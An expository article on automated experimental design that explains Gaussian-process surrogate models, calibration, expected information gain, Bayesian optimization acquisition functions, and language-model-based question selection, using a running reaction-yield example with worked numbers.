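# Automated experimental design with probabilistic models: when machine-guided experiments can be trusted

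## The loop of model, experiment and update

Automated experimental design uses a statistical model to choose which experiment to run next. The model predicts the result of every experiment the researchers could run and estimates how far off each prediction might be. A formula turns those numbers into a score for each experiment. A person or a robot runs the experiment with the highest score, and the result is used to update the model before the next choice. Chemists use the method to raise the yield of a reaction, and psychologists use it to pick the next question for a participant.

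The mathematics of experimental design predates its automation. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, trace it to the farm trials of the early twentieth century, when the statistician Ronald Fisher and his collaborators worked out how to arrange experiments to reveal real differences. In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed valuing an experiment by the information it provides, but for decades this was mostly too hard to compute. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, credits Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s, with the first new scientific findings from a machine running the whole cycle. Today a person may only need to write a request. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), the operator tells an AI agent to optimize the yield of a reaction within given bounds and lets it decide how to divide 20 experiments between starting points and later choices.

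### One reaction, step by step

Suppose a chemist wants to maximize a reaction's yield, the percentage of the starting material that becomes the wanted product. The chemist can use one of two solvents, DMF or toluene, at one of four temperatures, 70, 80, 90 or 100 °C. Each combination of solvent and temperature is a *design*, the settings of one experiment, so there are eight designs.

The chemist first states what yield to expect. Similar reactions have given about 40%, give or take 20 points, and this becomes the *prior*, the model's probabilities before it is given any results. The model is a *surrogate model*, a quick statistical substitute for running the reaction. It takes a design and returns a predicted yield with a standard deviation. The most common kind, the Gaussian process, assumes that similar designs give similar yields, and the chemist has to say how similar. Suppose the chemist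 decides that yields stay alike over about 20 °C, that repeat measurements differ by about 3 points, and that a result in one solvent gives no information about the other.

The first run, at 70 °C in DMF, gives 60%. The model now combines the prior with this result, and the outcome is the *posterior*: its probabilities after the data. For a DMF design *d* degrees away from the first run, the standard Gaussian-process formulas become

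- correlation *r* = exp(−*d*² / (2 × 20²))
- predicted yield = 40 + 0.98 × *r* × (60 − 40)
- standard deviation = 20 × √(1 − 0.98 × *r*²)

The factor 0.98 is 400/(400 + 9), the prior variance divided by the prior variance plus the measurement noise variance. *r* is near 1 close to the first run, so the prediction moves almost all the way to 60 and most of the uncertainty disappears. *r* falls towards 0 further away, and the prediction and its uncertainty return to their prior values.

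| Design | Predicted yield (%) | Standard deviation | Prediction plus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMF, 70 °C (already run) | 60 | 3 | 63 |
| DMF, 80 °C | 57 | 10 | 67 |
| DMF, 90 °C | 52 | 16 | 68 |
| DMF, 100 °C | 46 | 19 | 65 |
| Toluene, any temperature | 40 | 20 | 60 |

The last column scores each candidate experiment using a simple formula called an *acquisition function*. The score increases with both the predicted yield and the model's uncertainty, since an uncertain design might turn out better than predicted. The highest-scoring design is 90 °C in DMF, although the model predicts a lower yield there than at 70 °C.

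Suppose the chemist runs the reaction at 90 °C and gets 74%. The update also changes the predictions for neighbouring designs. At 100 °C the prediction rises from 46 to 69 and the standard deviation drops from 19 to 8. That design now scores 78, against 76 for repeating 90 °C, so the chemist tries 100 °C next. The prediction for toluene is still 40 plus or minus 20, because none of the experiments so far provide information about it.

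The loop repeats until the budget runs out or the yield stops rising. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, describe the same cycle in six steps and note that the algorithm will sometimes propose a design it has already tested. Repeating a test can be useful because it shows how noisy the measurements are and whether an apparent best result holds up.

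Real campaigns have longer lists of candidate experiments and slower starts. In *Bayesian optimization- and high-throughput-guided synthesis of monofluoroalkenes via defluorinative C–C bond formation*, the list holds 376 workable combinations of catalyst, base, solvent, loading and temperature, and a Gaussian process predicts the yield of each untested combination, with an uncertainty. The sugar-chemistry campaign in *Substrate specific closed-loop optimization of carbohydrate protective group chemistry using Bayesian optimization* began with 12 experiments, 11 of which gave no product. Yields began to rise steadily only after 30 experiments and levelled off after 63 experiments, with a best yield of 63%.

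Starting knowledge can come from a language model instead of the chemist. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) compares methods on simulated reactions with six settings, including temperature and the share of water in the solvent. A method that relied on a language model started in a good region but stalled well short of the best yield. An ordinary Gaussian process slowly got close to the best yield. A combination of the two started well and kept improving, at least in simulation.

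### When the model's numbers are wrong

The loop depends on the standard deviations being right. After the second run, the model predicts a yield of 69 at 100 °C with a standard deviation of 8, which gives a 90% interval of roughly 55 to 83. One run cannot confirm or refute that interval. A model is *calibrated* when its 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time, its 50% intervals half the time, and so on, so calibration has to be judged over many predictions. If the chemist checked a hundred 90% intervals and found the true yield inside only sixty, the model would be *overconfident*, meaning its standard deviations are too small for its errors.

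A model can easily be made overconfident by accident. If the chemist had set the model to assume that yields stay similar over 40 °C instead of 20 °C, the standard deviation at 100 °C after the single run at 70 °C would have been 13 instead of 19, with no extra evidence. Such mistakes are hard to notice with little data. In *Active Learning for Calibrating Entangling Gates via Surrogate-Based Optimization* (2026), a paper on tuning quantum computers, a Gaussian process was overconfident with 10 data points, but with 50 its uncertainty estimates were too large.

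A deeper fault is *misspecification*, where no setting of the model's parameters matches how the world produces the data. Suppose the chemist's model says that yield changes with temperature along a straight line, while the real yield peaks at 90 °C. No choice of slope and starting height can reproduce that peak, and more data from the loop will not help. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, point out that the experiments most informative about a straight line always lie at the two ends of the range. A loop that set out to learn the line would therefore keep running experiments at 70 °C and 100 °C. Its estimate of the slope would become more and more precise, but it would never test the middle of the range, where the peak is.

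### Learning and optimizing

The best next experiment depends on the chemist's goal, which the table of scores leaves implicit. A chemist who wants the best yield should run the reaction at 90 °C in DMF, while one who wants to learn how the reaction behaves should look only at the standard deviations, which favor toluene. A toluene run might well yield 15% and be useless for production, but it would teach the chemist more than any other experiment on the list. The difference between the two goals grows in later rounds. Once a run has yielded 74%, another DMF run at 95 °C might add a percentage point or two but teach almost nothing.

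When the goal is to learn, statisticians usually pick the design with the highest expected information gain, the amount by which its result should reduce the model's uncertainty. To find the best result, they use Bayesian optimization, as the chemist did above. Huan and colleagues call this second task "essentially different" from the design problems they survey, since the aim is only to find where a function is highest, not to learn its value everywhere else. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that both methods can still use the same Gaussian process and the same cycle of fitting, scoring and running, but they score candidate experiments differently. The two goals can also be combined. *Scaling Science* (2026) describes a method that picks the experiment expected to give the most information about where the best result lies.

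King describes a system called BATCHIE that chose which combinations of 206 drugs to test on 16 cell lines in order to learn to predict the whole table of responses. Its predictions were useful after about 4% of the possible experiments. Finding the single best combination would not have required spreading the tests in this way.

A person also has to define "best". *The Catechol Benchmark* (2025) scores a reaction by adding its yield and its selectivity (how much of the product is the wanted one), then subtracting penalties for heat and time. A run 50 degrees hotter loses three points. With a different weight on heat, the machine would optimize just as well but find a different optimum.

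### What the machine replaces

Most chemists have never used these methods. *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* (Taylor, Pomberger and colleagues, 2023) describes academic laboratories where chemists still search by experience and trial runs, often changing one factor at a time. In the running example, the chemist would fix DMF, try the four temperatures, settle on 90 °C, and then try toluene at 90 °C. If toluene gives 45% there, the chemist drops it. But toluene might have given 85% at 70 °C, which the chemist would never test because the procedure relies on the best temperature being the same in both solvents. When the effect of one setting depends on another, as it often does in chemistry, this method can lead to a false optimum with no sign that it is false.

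Factorial designs fix this by running every combination of chosen levels, here all eight designs. The chemist shuffles the order, so that a catalyst's gradual loss of activity is not mistaken for an effect of temperature, and then fits a statistical model to the results. Taylor and colleagues describe an example from work on vanillin. After first attempts with yields below 20%, the chemists ran 18 experiments, testing four factors at two levels each, plus two central points. Together with a second round of nine and some follow-up runs, this raised the selectivity of the reaction to 90.5%. The number of experiments grows quickly, however, because it equals the number of levels raised to the power of the number of factors. Seven factors at four levels would need 16,384 experiments. Researchers can instead run a fraction of the combinations, or spread their experiments evenly over the range,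 but they learn less.

A *reference campaign* is a series of experiments chosen at random, on a grid or by people, and compared with the series the machine chose. Without one, a figure for the machine's advantage means little. Random choice, which ignores all earlier results, is the usual baseline, and some models fail to beat it.

Grids, factorial designs and random lists are fixed before the first result. A loop can abandon a bad region after one measurement, and Rainforth and colleagues judge that adaptive designs usually do better for that reason. But King warns that stopping as soon as a pleasing result appears can invalidate ordinary statistical tests. Nair and Foppa (2026), in *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science*, add that machine-picked data are not a representative sample, and that it is often unclear whether the algorithm beat what an informed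 person would have chosen. A fair test would compare the algorithm with a good chemist, but many studies omit this comparison.

People also set the limits within which the optimizer searches. Chau, Miyai and Roper (2026), in *Breaking the Boundaries of Bayesian Optimization Utilizing Continuous Chemistry Digital Twins*, simulated a step in making the antibiotic ciprofloxacin and gave the optimizer a badly placed range of flow rates. It reached an output of 62 mg/mL, compared with 123 mg/mL when it could search the full range.

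### Three senses of trust

Trusting a machine-guided experiment may mean trusting that the machine picks good experiments, that its stated confidence is accurate, or that the final conclusion is true. Any of these can hold while another fails.

A model could predict a yield of 40 plus or minus 20 for all eight designs, whatever the data. If yields do spread that way, its intervals are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help choose a design. Every design gets the same score, so the choice is random.

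A model with poorly calibrated confidence can also make good choices. An overconfident model may still rank 100 °C above 80 °C, and the choice depends only on the ranking. Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, ran a thousand simulated searches with each of four kinds of surrogate model. Within any one kind, the better-calibrated searches did not end up closer to the optimum. Across kinds, better calibration was linked to finishing closer, and the worst-calibrated kind, a type of neural network, finished further from the optimum than random choice did (0.56 against 0.30 on a standardized scale). *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) reports that correcting a Gaussian process's uncertainties during the search led to better optima, though on a few test functions with five runs each. The two papers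 disagree about how much calibration helps the choice, but neither suggests that good calibration guarantees good choices, or the reverse.

The conclusion can be wrong even when the choices were sensible and the intervals sound. In the ciprofloxacin simulation, a chemist who reported 62 mg/mL as the process's maximum would have been wrong by a factor of two, because the better settings lay outside the range. Because readings are noisy, the highest of many is probably high partly by luck, and the winning design will tend to give a lower reading when someone repeats it. If all the DMF runs used a fresh bottle of catalyst and all the toluene runs an old one, the claim that DMF is the better solvent may be false even if the loop worked well. King's example of the same mistake is a fertilizer trial with the treated plants in one soil and the untreated plants in another.

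Each sense therefore needs its own test. Comparing how quickly the campaign and a reference campaign reach a high yield tests the choice of experiments. Comparing stated intervals with new results tests the confidence. Testing the conclusion requires a new experiment aimed at the claim, such as running both solvents side by side with reagent from the same bottle.

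## Choosing experiments to learn the most

Expected information gain, the usual score when the goal is to learn, comes from Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). Lindley took the idea from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and meant it for experiments that aim to add to knowledge rather than to reach a decision.

### Information in bits

Shannon measured uncertainty by *entropy*. If the possibilities have probabilities *p*, the entropy is H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47, and a certainty has 0. The information gained from an experiment is the entropy of the chemist's beliefs before the result minus the entropy afterwards. Since the chemist has to choose before seeing the result, Lindley averaged over all possible results, weighting each by its probability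 under the model. With *θ* for the unknown, *d* for the design and *y* for the result, the expected information gain is

- EIG(*d*) = H(*θ*) − average over *y* of H(*θ* given *y*)

Suppose the chemist finds an old bottle of catalyst and thinks it is equally likely to be active or spoiled, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Three tests are available. Test A comes out positive 90% of the time if the catalyst is active and 50% of the time if it is spoiled. For test B, the figures are 80% and 20%. Test C comes out positive half the time in either case.

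Test A has a 70% chance of a positive result, which would raise the probability that the catalyst is active from 50% to 64% and leave 0.94 bits of uncertainty. A negative result would lower the probability to 17% and leave 0.65 bits. The average is 0.853 bits, down from 1 bit before the test, so the expected gain is 0.147 bits. Test B would leave the chemist 80% sure one way or the other, which is 0.722 bits of uncertainty and a gain of 0.278 bits. Test C would not change the probability. A negative result from A would reduce uncertainty more (by 0.35 bits) than either result from B, but it has only a 30% chance of occurring.

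The same quantity has a second form, the *mutual information* between the result and the unknown:

- EIG(*d*) = H(*y*) − average over *θ* of H(*y* given *θ*)

This is the uncertainty about the result, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the chemist already knew the state of the catalyst.

| Test | Chance of a positive result | Uncertainty about the result (bits) | Uncertainty if the catalyst's state were known (bits) | Expected gain (bits) |
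|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.147 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| C | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

No result is less predictable than C's, but C would teach us nothing, because its result would be just as unpredictable to someone who knew the answer. Choosing the experiment with the least predictable result is therefore a mistake in general. Huan and colleagues point out that it is safe when the noise is the same for every design. In the yield example the noise was always 3 points, so the chemist could compare the standard deviations alone. If *s* is the standard deviation of a predicted yield, the gain in bits is ½ log₂(1 + (*s*/3)²). A toluene run gains about 2.8 bits, and repeating 70 °C in DMF gains 0.5.

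The expected gain is never negative, but a single result can leave the chemist less sure. A chemist who was 90% confident that the catalyst was active would drop to 69% after a negative result from B, and the uncertainty would rise from 0.47 to 0.89 bits. The result would still be useful if the earlier confidence was misplaced.

The ranking of experiments also depends on which unknown the chemist cares about. Huan and colleagues simulate a pollution-like source in a square region, with a drift that speeds up over time, and ask where to put one sensor. The best sensor position for locating the source is quite different from the best one for predicting the concentration at a chosen point later. The unknown can also include the form of the model. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) splits the information gain into the part about which family of models is right and the part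 about the parameters within a family, and chooses experiments by the sum of the two.

### The classical criteria

Long before computers could compute Lindley's measure in general, statisticians had workable criteria for linear models, in which the predicted result is a weighted sum of the unknowns. For example, a straight line relating yield to temperature has two unknowns, its height and its slope. In a linear model, the design alone determines how uncertain the estimates will be, so the chemist can compare designs before running any experiments. The criteria differ in how they combine several uncertainties into one number. *A-optimality* minimizes the sum of the variances of the estimates. *D-optimality* minimizes the volume of the region that is likely to contain the true values.

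A-optimality, which minimizes the sum of the variances, and D-optimality, which minimizes the volume of the joint uncertainty region, can favor different designs. Suppose there are two unknowns with uncorrelated errors. Design P would leave variances of 1 and 9, and design Q would leave 4 and 4. A-optimality favors Q because its variances sum to 8, while P's sum to 10. D-optimality favors P because, with uncorrelated errors, the volume depends on the product of the variances, which is 9 for P and 16 for Q. Now suppose the second unknown is a length and its unit changes from feet to yards, which divides its variance by nine. The sums become 2 for P and 4.4 for Q, so A-optimality now favors P too. Changing units does not change which design is D-optimal.

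For a linear model with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, Huan and colleagues show that the design with the highest expected information gain is the D-optimal one, in the version that takes the prior into account. In the example, P gains 0.42 bits more than Q. A-optimality instead minimizes the expected squared error of a single reported estimate, so it is the better choice if the chemist mainly cares about the average size of the errors in particular units.

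When the noise is known, the uncertainty left after an experiment with a linear model doesn't depend on the results, so the chemist can fix all the runs in advance without losing anything. In nonlinear models, it depends on both the results and the true values of the unknowns. A common fix is to plug in a best guess for those values, which Rainforth and colleagues find contradictory because the experiment is supposed to find them out. Expected information gain instead averages over the whole prior, which is sounder but much harder to compute.

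### An average inside an average

The catalyst example took a few lines of arithmetic because there were two hypotheses and two results. A realistic model may have dozens of continuous unknowns, and a result may be a whole spectrum. The gain is then the average of

- log₂ [ *p*(*y* given *θ* and *d*) / *p*(*y* given *d*) ]

over simulated pairs of *θ* and *y*. The top of the fraction is usually easy, because it is what the model predicts for a known *θ*. The bottom is the probability of the result when *θ* is unknown, which is itself an average over every possible value of *θ*. The computer needs a fresh one for every simulated result, and has to do all of this again for every candidate design.

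Nested Monte Carlo does this by brute force:

1. Draw a value of *θ* from the prior and simulate a result for the design.
2. Draw *M* new values of *θ* from the prior and average the probabilities they give to that result.
3. Take the logarithm of the ratio.
4. Repeat *N* times and average.

The computing required grows as *N* × *M*. According to the error rates given by Rainforth and colleagues, making the estimate ten times more accurate takes about 1,000 times the computing, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average. The estimate is also too high on average for any finite *M*. Only the ranking of designs matters, so this excess would do no harm if it were the same for every design. Huan and colleagues warn that it can vary a lot between designs, in which case the apparent best design can be far from the true one.

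Newer methods fit an approximation once and reuse it for every simulated result. One of them trains a function to estimate the posterior from a result. Putting that estimate into the formula gives a *variational lower bound*, a number that can't exceed the true gain. In test B, the correct posterior is 80% for whichever state the result makes more likely. If the function returns 80%, the bound equals the true gain, 0.278. The bound falls to 0.241 if the function returns 70% and to 0.214 if it returns 90%.

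The computer can raise this lower bound by adjusting the approximation and the design together, and if the approximation is good enough, the design that maximizes the bound also maximizes the gain itself. Fitting an approximation to the denominator gives an upper bound instead. The upper bound is useful for checking but unsuitable for this joint search, because a poor approximation would inflate the score. Computing both bounds gives a range that contains the true value.

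### One step at a time or planning ahead

*A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) credits Lindley with the rule that most learning loops still follow: run the experiment with the greatest expected information gain, update the model, and repeat until the total information gained reaches a set amount. The rule is called *greedy* or *myopic* because it ignores what each experiment makes possible later.

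Suppose the chemist also has an electronic detector. Its light shows green for an active catalyst and red for a spoiled one, but there is a 50% chance that somebody crossed the wires, which would swap the colors. Opening the case shows how the wires run but gives no information about the catalyst, and neither does reading the light without opening the case. Doing both reveals whether the catalyst is active, a gain of 1 bit. A chemist who has time for two steps and follows the greedy rule won't use the detector, because each of these steps scores 0 on its own. The chemist will run test B twice instead, which gains an average of 0.278 bits the first time and 0.182 the second, or 0.46 in all.

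Greedy choice has guarantees when experiments have diminishing returns, as with Test B, whose second run adds less information than its first. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves that under this condition, a set of observations picked greedily gives at least 1 − 1/*e*, about 63%, of the information in the best set of the same size. The detector doesn't meet this condition, because its reading is more informative after the chemist has looked inside.

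That result applies to a set of experiments fixed in advance. When tests are noise-free and each is chosen using earlier answers, *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) gives the strongest bound known at the time: the greedy rule's expected cost is at most ln(1/*p*) + 1 times the best possible, where *p* is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, the factor is about 8. This is a worst-case bound, and it leaves open the possibility that planning ahead could do much better than the greedy rule.

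When experiments differ in price, a greedy rule can choose the one with the highest expected gain per unit of expected cost. *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation* (2015) shows that, under stated conditions, this rule does as well as any strategy in the limit of a very large budget. The result gives less assurance when the budget is small, such as a chemist's 20 runs.

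Full planning means considering every experiment, every result it could have, the best next experiment after each result, and so on. With ten candidate experiments and two possible results each, there are 20 branches at every step and 3.2 million paths after five steps. Choosing all five experiments at once avoids this branching, but then the chemist can't use early results to choose later experiments.

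### Policies trained in advance

Researchers can plan before experiments begin by training a *design policy*, a function that takes the record of experiments so far and returns the next design. Huan and Marzouk trained the first such policies in 2016, but theirs still needed a posterior update after each result. Deep Adaptive Design, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a neural network that chooses the next design from the record without that update.

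Training uses only simulated experiments. The computer draws a value of *θ* from the prior, lets the network pick a sequence of designs, and simulates a result for each. It then scores the whole sequence and adjusts the network to raise the score. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) explains the score, which is a lower bound on the total information gained. It compares how well the true *θ* accounts for the record with how well a group of other values from the prior do. With *L* other values, the score can't exceed log₂(*L* + 1), so measuring a gain of 10 bits takes at least 1,023 other values.

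Because the score covers the whole sequence, a first step that yields no information can still get credit for making later steps more informative. The heavy computation is done before the experiment, so choosing the next design takes a single pass through the network. *MD-BED* (2026) and most other recent papers call this *amortizing*, because the computation from one long training run is spread over many experiments. It suits a survey or a psychology session, where a participant is waiting for the next question. Rainforth and colleagues report that these policies have also picked better designs than the greedy rule, partly because they plan ahead and partly because they avoid the errors of approximate posterior updates. These advantages depend on the simulator, though, and a policy trained on a wrong model carries the mistake into every experiment it runs.

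### Designs scored with language models

All these methods need a model that assigns probabilities to results, and for many questions nobody has written one. Since at least 2023, researchers have tried using a language model as that model. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) treats a clarifying question as an experiment, with the user's answer as the result and the solution the user wants as the unknown.

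*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the game of Twenty Questions. At each turn, the language model lists possible people or things, and the program discards any that conflict with earlier replies. The model then proposes questions and estimates how likely each answer would be for each remaining candidate. The program uses these probabilities to calculate each question's expected information gain and asks the question with the highest. In one example, the answer to "European?" has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, which drops to 0.17 once the person is known, for a gain of 0.80. The answer to a question about whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has 0.89 bits of uncertainty, but 0.88 remain once the person is known, for a gain of only 0.01. Like test C, this question has an unpredictable answer that reveals almost nothing useful.

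Across six models from 2024 and three categories, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply asking the model for a good question. With Mistral-Large guessing 100 celebrities, plain prompting succeeded 19% of the time and the full method 91%. Picking the question with the least predictable answer succeeded 68% of the time. Asking the model to judge which of the same candidate questions was most informative succeeded 36% of the time. So most of the benefit came from doing the calculation, and a good part of it from subtracting the second term.

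The calculation is slow, taking about 40 minutes a game in tests by Kriz and colleagues. They instead trained a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, to choose the questions. During training, a fixed list of 200 animals served as the prior, and a larger model, GPT-5, estimated how likely each answer was for each animal. The small model reasoned in text before each question and received a reward equal to the expected information gain. After training, it played a game in 39 seconds, 61 times faster than the BED-LLM method, and solved more games in most categories, including plants and countries, which it had never trained on. Before training, the model had performed worse when it reasoned first.

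The source of the probabilities mattered. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) also trains a model in this skill, but takes the probabilities from the model being trained. In a comparison by Kriz and colleagues, the version of that method without reasoning did no better than the untrained model. Their own method was sensitive to which animals it was trained on. A model trained only on mammals got no reward for asking whether the animal was a mammal, and afterwards did worse than the untrained model on other animals.

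Kriz and colleagues also tested whether planning ahead helps. They built a diagnosis task in which a first question that looks useless unlocks the informative ones. A model trained with rewards for two steps learned to ask that question, and it identified the disease far more often than a model trained with rewards for one step. In ordinary Twenty Questions, looking ahead helped only a little. On simulated patients from MediQ, a medical question-asking benchmark, one-step training on made-up disease games raised diagnostic accuracy from 90.5% to 94.7% in dermatology and from 84.8% to 90.2% in other specialties. These gains are encouraging but could easily be due to chance, since they amount to four more correct cases out of 95 and five more out of 92.

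Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, moved from games to published biology. Each problem had a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain cancer cell line, and 16 related experiments with hidden results. The program picked experiments one at a time and received each result before picking the next. The researchers trained a model called Ibis0 to give calibrated probabilities, and a second model to simulate results. To score an experiment, the program used the second model to simulate one result that supported the claim under test and one that did not. It then weighted the two results by their probabilities and calculated how far each would shift belief in the hypothesis. This takes five model calls per experiment, instead of the many draws that nested Monte Carlo needs.

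The first experiment chosen this way gave 0.155 bits of information on average. The best of the prompted models, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gave 0.062, and random choice gave 0.023. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when asked to pick an experiment itself, so its calibrated probabilities improved the choice only when a program used them to compute the expected gain. This margin should be discounted somewhat because an Ibis0 model both guided the choices and measured the bits, and the advantage over the prompted models disappeared in the drug data. The method needed 30 to 40% fewer experiments than random choice to move belief equally far toward the true answer, but it was only slightly ahead of Opus 5 on this measure.

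## Choosing experiments to find the best result

A chemist who wants only the highest yield doesn't need to know exactly how badly a poor solvent performs. Bayesian optimization scores each possible experiment by how much it might improve on the best result so far. Harold Kushner proposed an early version in 1964, and Jonas Močkus developed it in the 1970s. According to Frazier's *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018), the method suits problems with no known formula for the result, a budget of a few hundred experiments at most, and usually no more than 20 settings to adjust.

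The loop is the same one the chemist followed with DMF and toluene, except that it usually starts with several experiments, spread over the range or picked at random, before the model is used to choose one. It can also stop before the budget runs out if a result is good enough.

In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this loop with a robot that mixes red, yellow and blue food coloring with water. The goal was to match the absorbance of a target mixture at three wavelengths. The first 12 mixtures were random, and the algorithm then chose 36 more, one at a time. The model needed only the three dye volumes as inputs because water brought every mixture to 250 microliters. Three Gaussian processes predicted the three absorbances, and the program used these predictions to calculate how close a mixture would come to the target. Modeling each absorbance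 separately preserved information about which wavelength was off and in which direction, which a simpler, single model of the total error would have discarded.

Frazier allows the final choice to be either the design with the best measured result or the one with the best predicted result. Choosing by the predicted result is safer when measurements are noisy.

### Fitting a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process treats the yields of all designs, tried and untried, as jointly normal. Each yield follows a bell curve, and a function called the *kernel* sets how strongly the yields of any two designs go together. The DMF and toluene example used the commonest kernel:

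- *k*(*x*, *x*′) = *s*² exp(−*d*² / (2*ℓ*²))

Here *d* is the distance between the two designs, *s* is the prior standard deviation (20 points in the example) and *ℓ* is the *length scale*, the distance over which yields stay alike (20 °C). The example's formulas covered a single result. For any number of results, the prediction and its variance at a design *x* are

- *μ*(*x*) = *m* + **k**ᵀ (**K** + *σₙ*² **I**)⁻¹ (**y** − *m*)
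- *σ*²(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**ᵀ (**K** + *σₙ*² **I**)⁻¹ **k**

where *m* is the prior mean, **y** lists the results, **k** lists the kernel values between *x* and each design already run, **K** is the table of kernel values among the designs already run, *σₙ* is the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and **I** is the identity matrix, which adds the noise variance to the diagonal of **K**.

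The prediction is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of how far each result departed from it. With a prior mean of 40%, yields of 60% at 70 °C and 74% at 90 °C give departures of 20 and 34 points. For a DMF run at 100 °C, the formula gives them weights of −0.30 and 1.04, so the prediction is 40 − 0.30 × 20 + 1.04 × 34, or about 69%. The weight on the 70 °C run is negative because a lower yield there would mean the curve was climbing more steeply towards 90 °C.

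The variance formula does not contain **y**, so once the chemist has fixed the kernel and the noise, the uncertainty depends only on which experiments were run, as it does in a linear model.

The chemist rarely knows the length scale or the noise, so the software estimates them, usually by picking the values that make the observed results most probable. With few results, these estimates are unreliable. After the two DMF runs, a length scale of 40 °C makes the data only 5% more probable than 20 °C does, but it changes the prediction for 100 °C from 69 with a standard deviation of 8 to 75 with a standard deviation of 5. Frazier describes two remedies. The chemist can put a prior on the length scale that discourages implausible values, or the software can average its predictions over many plausible length scales.

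Each setting normally gets its own length scale, because a yield may vary on a scale of 20 °C for temperature and two hours for reaction time. Irrelevant settings then drop out automatically, since a very long length scale means that changing the setting makes no difference (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010, *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*). The kernel above assumes very smooth curves. The main alternative, the Matérn kernel, has an extra parameter that allows rougher ones.

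### Expected improvement and the upper confidence bound

Suppose the best yield so far is 80% and the chemist has two candidates. The model predicts 82% for X, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and 78% for Y, with a standard deviation of 10.

Kushner's rule picks the design most likely to beat the best so far, which is X, with an 84% chance compared with 42% for Y. But X has only a 2% chance of reaching 86, while Y has a 21% chance. The rule ignores the size of the gain unless the chemist sets a minimum improvement, and then the choice depends heavily on that minimum. With a minimum of five points, the chances become 7% for X and 24% for Y, so the rule picks Y. Brochu and colleagues warn that too small a minimum keeps the search close to the current best, and too large a minimum makes it slow to refine a promising design.

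*Expected improvement* counts the size of the gain as well as its chance. A result below 80 uses up a run but leaves the best yield where it was, so it counts as zero. A result above 80 counts by the amount of the excess. The average over the bell curve is

- *Z* = (*μ* − best) / *σ*
- EI = (*μ* − best) × Φ(*Z*) + *σ* × φ(*Z*)

where Φ(*Z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *Z*, and φ(*Z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *Z*.

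The *upper confidence bound* is simpler. It adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the prediction:

- UCB = *μ* + *κσ*

The score in the DMF and toluene example was an upper confidence bound with a multiplier *κ* of 1. The table uses 2.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted yield | 82 | 78 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 10 |
| *Z* | 1 | −0.2 |
| Φ(*Z*), the chance of beating 80 | 0.841 | 0.421 |
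| φ(*Z*) | 0.242 | 0.391 |
| Expected improvement | 2 × 0.841 + 2 × 0.242 = 2.17 | −2 × 0.421 + 10 × 0.391 = 3.07 |
| Upper confidence bound, multiplier 2 | 82 + 4 = 86 | 78 + 20 = 98 |

Y does better on both scores, so the chemist runs Y, even though the result will probably fall short of 80. The choice depends on Y's standard deviation of 10, and it can reverse if the model's estimate of that number is wrong, as the section on calibration shows.

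Running X is *exploiting*, or using what the model has already learned, and running Y is *exploring*. The upper confidence bound trades one against the other at a fixed rate. With a multiplier of 2, one extra point of standard deviation counts as much as two points of predicted yield for every design. With a multiplier below 0.5, the rule would choose X.

Expected improvement gives uncertainty little weight, relative to predicted yield, in a design that already looks good and a lot of weight in one that looks poor. One more point of predicted yield raises the score by Φ(*Z*), and one more point of standard deviation raises it by φ(*Z*). A point of standard deviation therefore counts as much as about 0.3 points of predicted yield for X, 0.9 for Y, and 3.3 for a design predicted three standard deviations below the best so far.

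Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) point out in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* that both extremes of the multiplier fail. Always running the design with the highest prediction tends to trap the search on a minor peak, and always running the most uncertain design wastes experiments on regions that cannot hold the best design. The data do not determine which multiplier to use between these extremes. After the second DMF run, multipliers of 1 and 2 both select 100 °C in DMF, but a multiplier of 3 selects toluene. Srinivas and colleagues raise the multiplier slowly during the campaign, which lets them prove a limit on how much the search can lose. The next section examines this guarantee.

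Late in a campaign, expected improvement is so close to zero for most designs that the computer rounds it to zero and cannot tell them apart. Many programs therefore maximize its logarithm, as Qin and colleagues did. *Joint Parameter and State-Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes the logarithm as the more stable form. Noise causes another problem, because the "best so far" may be a lucky reading. Brochu and colleagues replace it with the highest predicted yield among the designs already run.

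Expected improvement also ignores what an experiment reveals about other designs. A simulation of a reaction, for example, can never set a new record yield, so it scores zero however informative it is. Frazier describes an alternative, the *knowledge gradient*, which scores an experiment by how much it should raise the highest predicted yield across all designs.

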